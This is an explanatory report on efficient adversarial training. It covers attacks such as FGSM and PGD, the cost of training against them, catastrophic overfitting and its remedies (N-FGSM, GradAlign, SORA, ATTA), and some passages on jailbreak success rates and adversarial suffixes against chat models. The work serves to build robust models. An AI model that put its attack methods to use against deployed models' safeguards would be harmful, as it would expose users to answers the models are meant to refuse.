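# Efficient adversarial training for vision transformers and language models

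## What adversarial training is and where its cost comes from

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model robust to inputs altered to fool it. During training, the developer attacks the current model by altering training inputs to raise its error, then trains it to give the right answers anyway. The idea is more than a decade old, and *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) still calls the 2017 version the de facto standard. The drawback of adversarial training is that it takes a lot of computation, because attacking a neural network is itself an optimisation problem, and it adds a new one for every training example at every update. Researchers working on efficient adversarial training mostly try to reduce the computation the attack needs without making it too weak to be worth training on.

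### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, or by adding a string of text, to make a model give a wrong answer or misbehave. Changes to an image can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

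"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear functions. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. Each input changes by only ε, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and all the shifts push the sum in the same direction.

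The perturbation budget ε makes "slightly" precise. It is the largest change an attacker is allowed to make, measured by a stated norm. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to an input x that the classifier labels correctly. Another input z is an adversarial example if it gets a different label, lies within distance ε of x, and is still a valid image. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale, often written 8/255 or 0.031.

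Text has no convenient measure of how large a change is, because swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Research on language models therefore often limits the position and length of the change, for example by letting the attacker append a suffix of a fixed number of tokens.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one expression:

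min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and E is the average over such pairs from the data. The model's parameters are θ. The perturbation δ comes from S, the set of all changes within the budget. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y.

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss with the model fixed. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only the zero perturbation.

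The formulation is appealing because a small loss at the true inner maximum rules out every attack within the budget. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice the robustness is only as good as the attack used to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues update the parameters with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input the attack produces. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the maximiser is exact and the function is smooth. Neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

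### From one gradient step to PGD-k

The cheapest attack uses a single gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value rises. Backpropagation computes it the same way it computes gradients for the parameters. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. If the loss were linear in the input within the budget, FGSM would find its exact maximum. Training partly on FGSM examples cut one network's error on FGSM-altered handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

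The loss is usually not straight over that distance. Projected gradient descent with k steps, PGD-k, therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge.

Under the settings Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 (ε = 8, α = 2, k = 7), a pixel with an original value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack begins at a random point in that range, say 103. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives the gradient. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, the pixel goes to 105. If it stays positive, the next step takes the pixel to 107. A third would take it to 109, outside the range, so the projection sets it back to 108. The other pixels have moved too, so by the fourth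 step the gradient at this pixel may have changed sign, in which case the pixel drops to 106. All the pixels move at once, and after seven steps the image is a PGD-7 adversarial example. Each step needs a complete forward and backward pass because the gradient changes as the image does.

One PGD run per example seems to be enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. But a single step can be too few. When they trained networks on one-step FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks had no robustness to PGD, a failure related to what later work named catastrophic overfitting.

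### What a pass through a transformer involves

The compute a pass takes depends on the model. This report covers transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors. For text, software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches and used a learned linear map to turn each patch into a vector. An image of H by W pixels with patches of side p gives HW/p² patches, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 vectors. Their vision transformer adds one more vector and uses its final state to classify the image.

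From there on the two kinds of model do much the same thing. Each layer contains a self-attention block and a feed-forward block. In self-attention, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its vector, and the block combines them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. The layer compares each query with every key, the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and the output at each position is a weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel with different learned matrices. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, then processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original width. ViT-Base,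 a common vision transformer, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of width 768, MLP hidden layers of 3,072 neurons and 86 million parameters.

Attention compares every position with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. For short sequences these comparisons are a small part of the total, and the computation for a pass is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule of thumb of about 6N operations per token for a forward and backward pass through a model with N parameters, with the backward pass taking twice as many as the forward. For ViT-Base, which processes each image as 197 tokens, this comes to roughly 100 billion operations per image.

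### A cost model, and a check against the clock

Each update in PGD-k adversarial training needs k passes to build the attack and one pass to train on the result. With U updates, and c for the cost of one pass over a batch:

total cost ≈ U × (k + 1) × c

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same k + 1 factor relative to ordinary training. For k = 10, each update takes eleven passes, ten of which (91%) are used for the attack.

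Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, timed this case on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card and a large convolutional network (a model older in design than the transformer, but the count of passes is the same). Generating attacks took 1,813 of 2,027 minutes, or 89%. They also varied the number of steps:

| Attack steps in training | Total minutes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack |
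|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 93.2% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 785 | 90.0% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 1,140 | 85.2% | 43.6% |
| 10 | 2,027 | 87.5% | 47.1% |

Training time grows almost exactly linearly, by about 177 minutes per extra step, but the robustness gains shrink. Going from one step to three added 19 points of robustness and took 350 more minutes, while the next seven steps added under 6 points and took more than 1,200 more minutes.

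The training part of the ten-step run took 214 minutes, so an attack pass took a little over four-fifths as long as a training pass, probably because an attack needs gradients for the input and can skip those for the weights. The same ratio fits other hardware well. Shafahi and colleagues report 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 and 780 for ordinary training, a factor of 6.9. The formula gives 8 if each attack pass counts as a full training pass, and 6.9 if attack passes are discounted by this ratio.

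Ordinary training took Zheng and colleagues only 55 minutes, so their adversarial training was 37 times slower, rather than the 11 times that the k + 1 factor predicts. Even excluding the attack, adversarial training took nearly four times as long as the whole ordinary run. They report time to convergence, so the ordinary model probably needed far fewer updates. The k + 1 factor compares runs with equal U, but in practice U may differ.

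Newer measurements are similar. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), generating perturbations took 85% to 99% of the time per batch across three object detectors. The share can be lower for language models. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) put it at about two-thirds for latent adversarial training with eight PGD steps. This method perturbs a model's internal activations at a chosen layer. The formula would give 89%, but the method also trains on the clean input at each update, which adds a second training pass. If an attack pass also takes two-thirds of the compute of a training pass, as it should when it skips the weight gradients entirely, the share falls to 73%. Starting the attack partway up the network lowers it further, because the layers below need no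 recomputation.

### Where the cost can come down

The most obvious way to reduce computation is to lower k, the number of attack steps. Cutting ten steps to one would reduce the passes from eleven to two, if a single step can be made to work.

The attack's starting point also affects how much compute training needs, though less obviously. Standard PGD starts from a new random point each time training returns to an example, and discards the perturbation it found in the previous epoch (one full pass through the training data). If that perturbation still works against the slightly changed model, a short attack that starts from it can be as strong as a long one that starts from a random point.

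Using fewer tokens or parameters reduces c, the compute needed for each pass. A vision transformer can use fewer tokens by dropping less important image patches. Training can use fewer parameters by switching to a smaller subnetwork early on, or by keeping the full model and using a pruned copy only to compute the attacks. Updating fewer parameters while still running the whole model mainly reduces the compute for the training pass. At k = 10, eliminating that compute entirely would save only one-eleventh of the total.

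Attacks on language models are harder to compute because text is made of discrete tokens. Unlike pixel values, tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so a gradient step on a token's embedding produces a vector that corresponds to no token. An attacker who wants actual text has to try out substitutions, and a 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of about 50,000 has some 10⁹⁴ possible values. Each round of that search needs many extra passes through the model to test candidates. Attacking the embeddings directly makes ordinary PGD possible again, but the model then trains on inputs that don't correspond to any real text.

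### How robustness is scored

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy, which papers on text call accuracy under attack, is accuracy on inputs altered by a named attack within a stated budget. It can vary considerably with the attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean inputs and, at the same ε, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

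PGD-20 is the most common test in the older papers. AutoAttack is stricter. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks: two versions of PGD with automatically set step sizes and different losses, one attack that minimises the size of the perturbation, and one that uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them.

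A model's accuracy is normally a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Pan and Yao's standard PGD-trained model scored 46.7% under PGD-20, 46.3% under PGD-50 and 44.3% under AutoAttack, so adding steps lowered accuracy less than adding different attacks did. A gap of twenty points would suggest that training had made PGD an unreliable test without making the model robust.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output they want, so a lower rate is better for the defender, unlike with accuracy. For classifiers, researchers often calculate it only over inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy of 87.3% and robust accuracy of 45.8% then correspond to a success rate of about 48%.

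For chatbots, success means roughly that the model gave a harmful answer it should have refused, and a person or program has to judge whether the answer qualifies. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of seven language models depended on how success was measured. The attacker's effort also matters, and the success rate alone doesn't measure it. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), three attacks of ten steps each succeeded every time against the base version of Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, but the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate ranged from 9 to 59 trillion operations.

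## Training with a single attack step, and why it can collapse

Researchers long dismissed training with a single attack step because FGSM-trained networks had failed against PGD. Methods from 2019 and 2020 showed that it could work, but also that it can fail abruptly partway through a run. Most research on single-step training since then has tried to prevent that failure. The experiments below all used convolutional networks; later sections cover single-step training of vision transformers and one-step attacks on chat models.

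### Free adversarial training and YOPO

Backpropagation computes gradients from the loss back to the first layer's weights. Continuing to the input gives the input gradient as well, with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues used this in Free adversarial training, where each backward pass produces both gradients. The optimiser uses the weight gradient to update the model, and the attack uses the input gradient to move every pixel by the full ε, then clips the perturbation to the budget.

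Free training takes only one attack step per pass, so it repeats each batch m times in a row and lets the perturbation build up over the repeats. It also divides the number of epochs by m to keep the number of updates the same as in ordinary training. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous batch, even though the images are different.

In the cost model, the factor k + 1 falls to 1. With m = 8 repeats, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training and about a seventh of the time for PGD-7 training. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.8%, a point higher than with PGD-7 training, and clean accuracy was 86.0%, about a point lower. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.9%. Raising m from 8 to 10 lowered clean accuracy by two points and did not improve robustness.

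*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces computation differently, using the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. Its method, YOPO, makes one full pass to find how the loss depends on the first layer's output, holds that result fixed, and takes n attack steps that recompute only the first layer. It does this m times per batch, so YOPO-5-2 (m = 5, n = 2) takes ten attack steps with five full passes. YOPO was four to five times faster than PGD training at comparable accuracy. Free training is almost the special case n = 1, except that YOPO accumulates the weight gradients and applies them once per batch. The extra first-layer steps may not add much. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the same kind of network with Free training, it reached 48.03% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.98% for YOPO.

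### Fast AT

Free training takes full-sized FGSM steps and still produces robust networks, whereas plain FGSM training doesn't. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the starting point made the difference. Plain FGSM starts at the clean image, and Free training starts from a leftover perturbation. Their method, Fast AT, starts from a random point in the budget and takes one step:

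δ₀ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]

δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε )

The random start raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Increasing the step size α from 8/255 to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.1%, but at α = 16/255 it fell to 0%.

Fast AT needs one pass for the attack and one to update the weights. An epoch took 13 seconds with Free training, 25 with Fast AT and 105 with PGD-7, close to the 1:2:8 ratio expected from the number of passes each method needs. Free training still took longer overall than Fast AT because it needed 80 epochs, rather than 15, to reach 45% robust accuracy.

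Wong and colleagues' best-known result is a CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training. Their run of the original PGD-7 code took 83 hours. Most of the speed-up came from half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which lets training finish in fewer epochs. With both techniques, PGD-7 reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack accounts for a factor of about 2.8 and the other changes for a factor of about 280. With 69 minutes of training, PGD-7 reached 50.7%, well above Fast AT's best result, so the claim that one step is as effective as PGD holds only against the older PGD results.

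On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Fast AT took 12 hours and Free training took 52, with the same robustness at ε = 2/255. Fast AT replaced Free training as the usual low-compute method. Later single-step methods have replaced Fast AT because its random start did not reliably prevent collapse.

### What catastrophic overfitting is

Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly falls to near zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or rises. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives a rule for identifying it from a training log. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images must drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%.

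*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case. Around epoch 23 of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Pan saved the weights more often and found that the whole fall took about 75 batches, a fraction of an epoch.

In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training images and worse on new ones. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD fools the model on its training images too, so the model has overfitted to the single-step attack used in training. Its accuracy on unaltered test images can even improve. In one of Pan's runs, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%.

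Robust overfitting is a separate problem from this collapse, and it also affects PGD training. Over a long training run, robust accuracy slowly declines on test images while it keeps rising on training images. This can happen even when a method prevents the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also distinguishes the gradual decline from a sudden fall to near 0%.

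Accuracy against the training attack still looks good after a collapse, and a short PGD test can miss the problem too. After a collapse, Pan's network scored 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255 but failed under ten steps.

### How the loss surface bends

FGSM depends on the loss being nearly linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with a measure they call gradient alignment, which is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image x and the gradient at a random point within the budget around x. A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, as they would if the loss were linear, and a value near 0 means they are almost perpendicular. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

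A simplified case shows why this defeats FGSM. Suppose the budget is 8. In a healthy network, the loss rises all the way from 0 to 8 along the direction in which FGSM moves the image, so the full step reaches a point with high loss. If the surface bends, the loss might instead rise until 4 and then fall, returning at 8 to its value on the clean image. FGSM measures an upward slope at 0 and jumps to 8, where the network classifies the image correctly. An attack that takes steps of 2 and recomputes the slope after each one stops near 4, where the network may well be wrong.

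Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in a real network. After a collapse, they attacked the network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to lower the loss at the distances the training attack reaches, but not at the distances in between. They attribute it to an attack step that is large, fixed in size and nearly constant in direction. Some training examples then stop being adversarial. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, identified "abnormal" examples, for which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it.

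Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the problem to particular filters.

The bent loss surface explains why FGSM fails after the collapse, but it's less clear what starts the bending. According to *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021), keeping the loss nearly linear may be enough to prevent a collapse but isn't necessary. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network overfits to a trigger in its training images.

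Pan instead compared the weights at each checkpoint with their running average, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and evaluated networks at points on the straight line between the two. For the collapsed checkpoints, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. If the loss is that flat, its gradient can't push the weights back. This is compatible with the geometric account and explains why a collapsed run rarely recovers by itself.

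### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Wong and colleagues did this for plain FGSM by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch, and the resulting network reached 38.9% robust accuracy. But its clean accuracy was only 71.1%, about 14 points below that of a completed Fast AT run with the same step size.

A random start mostly raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Fast AT, which adds a random start, worked up to 9/255, but its robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Free training and even PGD-2 also collapsed at larger budgets.

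Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' explanation for Fast AT's success, which was that random starts produce more varied perturbations. When they forced every PGD training perturbation to change each pixel by exactly ±ε, robust accuracy hardly changed (50.6% against 50.5%). They argued that a random start instead makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. With early stopping for both, plain FGSM with no randomness and a step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 matched Fast AT (45.4% against 45.6%).

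Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

Here η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty directly encourages high gradient alignment. GradAlign prevented collapse at budgets as large as 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But because the penalty is computed from gradients, minimising it requires backpropagating through a backward pass. This made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, which cancels most of the time saved by using a single step.

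de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper way. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes an FGSM step of ε from there, and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. Clipping can cancel much of the attack. Take a pixel of value 100 and a budget of 8. If Fast AT's random start puts the pixel at 106 and the gradient is positive, the step of 10 takes it to 116 and clipping returns it to 108. The attack has moved the pixel by only 2. N-FGSM might start at 112, and its step of 8 then takes the pixel to 120, where it stays.

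N-FGSM takes the same amount of compute as Fast AT and matched or beat GradAlign's robustness in most of de Jorge and colleagues' tests. The noise is essential. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. N-FGSM's perturbations are longer than Fast AT's, yet the network doesn't collapse, which is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface during training, much as GradAlign's penalty does.

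N-FGSM's gap to PGD-10 grows with the budget, and it needed different noise or a smaller step in a few cases, such as noise of 4ε for a wide network at ε = 16/255. GradAlign needed more adjustment, as De Jorge and colleagues had to change λ for every budget. For the wide network on a set of house-number photographs, they found no competitive GradAlign setting at 6/255 or above.

Another way to keep the loss straight is to penalise the loss values themselves. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, proposed a method called ELLE. It picks two random points x₁ and x₂ within the budget and a third point between them, x₃ = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, and adds a multiple of

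[ L(x₃) − a·L(x₁) − (1 − a)·L(x₂) ]²

to the training loss. The expression is zero if the loss is linear between the points. It takes three extra forward passes but no double backpropagation. A version that adjusts the penalty's strength during training helps most at large budgets, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found.

Pan compares these methods at ε = 8/255, using results released with Pan and Yao's benchmark:

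| Training method | Cost | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | one pass per update | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Fast AT | two passes | 43.1% (± 5.3) | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | about 3 times plain FGSM | 48.0% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | two passes | 47.8% | 18.8% |
| ELLE | two passes and three forward passes | 32.5% (± 25.3) | 18.8% |
| PGD with averaged weights | several passes | 50.5% | 19.8% |

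The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. ELLE's is so large that at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these numbers. On this evidence, N-FGSM has the best trade-off between performance and computation of the five single-step methods, since it does about as well as GradAlign with much less computation.

### SORA: choosing the step size from the curvature

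All these methods keep the step size fixed. If the problem is that a fixed step overshoots the peak of the loss, the attack could take a shorter step wherever the loss surface curves. Earlier adaptive methods set the step size from the size of the gradient or from how closely the random noise aligned with the gradient. SORA (Teymourian et al., ICML 2026) estimates where the loss peaks.

It does so with two gradients. The first, g, is the gradient with respect to the image at the random start, which the attack already computes. The second, g′, is the gradient with respect to the image after the attack step. Training already runs backpropagation on that attacked image, so extending it by one layer to the input gives g′, as in Free training.

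The cosine between g and g′ is a measure called PertAlign. It stays close to 1 while the surface is nearly linear and drops towards zero in a collapse. For a small step of size α in direction v,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α² / 2) · ‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv / ‖g‖

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g. PertAlign therefore falls when the gradient turns as the image moves along the attack direction.

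In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure, gradient alignment, began to fall at the same point, so PertAlign's advantage is that it takes less computation. Gradient alignment needs an additional gradient at a random point.

For the step size, SORA uses a related ratio. If p = sign(g) is the direction of the attack, the loss at the start rises along p with slope pᵀg, which equals ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. At the end of the step the slope is pᵀg′. Their ratio is

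r = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

A ratio r of 1 means the slope hasn't changed, 0 means the step ended exactly at the top, and a negative value means the step went past it. Unlike the cosine, r keeps the size of the slope, which is needed to work out how far away the top is.

The derivation treats the loss along p as a quadratic curve:

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α·pᵀg + (α² / 2)·pᵀHp

The slope of such a curve changes at a constant rate. It goes from ‖g‖₁ at the start to r‖g‖₁ after a step of α, so it reaches zero at

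α* = α / (1 − r)

In the simplified example above, the slope at 8 was the opposite of the slope at 0, so r = −1 and α* = 8/2 = 4, the top of the hill. If the slope had only halved by the end of the step, r would be 0.5 and α* would be 16, so the full step would be safe.

Quadratic approximations are poor over long distances, so SORA changes the formula in two ways. It replaces the α on top with a small constant, α₀ = 0.02 (about 5/255), and caps the result at 2ε:

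α* = min( 2ε, α₀ / (1 − r) ) if r < 1, and 2ε otherwise

At ε = 8/255, the cap applies whenever r is above about 0.68. At r = −1, the step shrinks to about 2.6/255. The method then draws a separate step size for each colour value of each pixel, uniformly between 0 and α*, so that training never uses one fixed distance.

SORA uses g′ to choose the attack step, but g′ becomes available only after the attack has taken that step. Computing it in advance would require a third full pass, where Fast AT uses two. SORA instead sets the step using a running average of the ratio r from earlier batches, which it updates after each batch with a weight of 5% on the newest value. The only extra computation is the last layer of backpropagation and a little arithmetic.

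Teymourian and colleagues argue that using one batch's curvature for another batch's images should work because the weights change only slightly between updates and all batches come from the same distribution. They also point out that a collapse affects all images together, so one step size for the whole batch can respond to it.

### How well SORA works

Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings in all their tests. The clearest differences appeared on PathMNIST, which contains small images of colon tissue, and ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Both tests used the convolutional network PreActResNet-18 with ε = 8/255. Lin, Yu and Liu's method, AAER, penalises abnormal examples.

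| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The PathMNIST result mainly shows that SORA worked where N-FGSM and AAER failed almost completely. On ImageNet-100, where all three worked, SORA's robustness was 3.0 points higher than N-FGSM's and 1.4 points higher than AAER's, though its clean accuracy was also about eight points higher than either's.

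The other methods each used the single best configuration from earlier work, which may not have suited medical images. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings. For some methods they found none that worked well on PathMNIST, and for others the settings that did work hurt accuracy on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Like SORA, the single-step method ELLE stayed robust on the medical images, but it used considerably more computation or memory.

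They also removed parts of SORA one at a time on PathMNIST:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| Without random sampling of steps | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| With the step size clamped | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| Without the optimal step size | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

SORA's robustness depends mostly on the curvature formula. Removing it lowered robustness by 28 points, whereas removing the random sampling lowered it by 0.2. The small effect of sampling gives little support to the claim, part of the epsilon-overfitting argument, that random variety in the perturbations matters, at least once the step size adapts. Full SORA's 45.56% accuracy under PGD-10 is about ten points above its AutoAttack accuracy in the main comparison. That gap is larger than usual, so the PGD figures probably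 overstate the robustness of all four versions.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step throughout training, apart from a few early batches, while on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step. Adapting the step is therefore mostly a safeguard for datasets on which a fixed step would fail, and a developer may not know in advance which datasets those are.

### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy repairs the weights after a collapse has started. Many training programs already keep a running average of the weights, and in a collapse this average loses its robustness much later than the weights themselves, if at all. After each epoch, the remedy measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the remedy replaces the current weights with the average.

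The threshold has to be high enough to ignore the dips in healthy runs but low enough to catch the start of a collapse. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 10 missed the first bad epoch, so the run reset to an average that had already deteriorated and finished with an AutoAttack accuracy of 7.9%. The same run with a threshold of 8 finished at 50.6%.

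Pan combined the guard with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard, and none did with it. With the guard, average AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest two-pass methods. Pan's comparison doesn't include SORA, and four successful runs are too few to rule out even a high rate of collapse. The guard also can't restore robustness in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drift along with the current ones, leaving no robust version to go back to.

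## Reusing adversarial examples from one epoch to the next

Training can save each image's perturbation and improve it a little every epoch, so that single gradient steps add up to a strong attack. Zheng and colleagues built ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples) on this idea, and several later methods also start the attack from a past perturbation.

### Transferability between checkpoints

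Transferability is the degree to which an adversarial example made against one model, the source, also fools another model, the target. Attackers use it against models whose weights they can't see, and it also makes it possible to compute attacks on a pruned copy of a model. Zheng and colleagues measured it in two ways, using examples made against the source:

error-rate transferability = (examples that fool the target) / (examples that fool the source)

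loss transferability = (loss on the target) / (loss on the source)

A value of 1 means the examples work as well on the target as on the source. The loss ratio is the finer measure, because an example can weaken and still fool the target. Zheng and colleagues describe both ratios with the source in the numerator, but they treat higher values as better transfer, which is only correct with the target in the numerator, as it is here.

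They trained a network with PGD-10 and saved its checkpoints from the three epochs before the one they used as the target. They also trained three more networks the same way from different random seeds. Attacks made against the earlier checkpoints scored above 0.93 on both measures, on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. Attacks made against the networks from other seeds transferred less well.

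### How attack strength accumulates

High transferability means only that an old perturbation keeps most of its strength. To test whether reusing a perturbation also makes it stronger, Zheng and colleagues attacked the oldest of several consecutive checkpoints with a few PGD steps. They then carried the perturbation to each later checkpoint in turn, took the same number of steps there, and measured the loss on the last one.

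On CIFAR-10, one step on each of 10 checkpoints gave the same loss as 12 ordinary PGD steps on the last checkpoint alone. On MNIST, one step on each of 40 checkpoints matched 35 ordinary steps. A step against an old checkpoint was therefore about as effective as a step against the current model. In training, the old steps were already computed in earlier epochs, so the attack needs only one new pass per image, while PGD-12 would need 12.

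### The ATTA algorithm

In each epoch, ATTA-k loads the stored perturbed version of each image, applies the usual random augmentation, takes k attack steps from there, updates the weights on the result and stores the new perturbation. The budget still limits the distance from the original image, so the perturbation can't keep growing.

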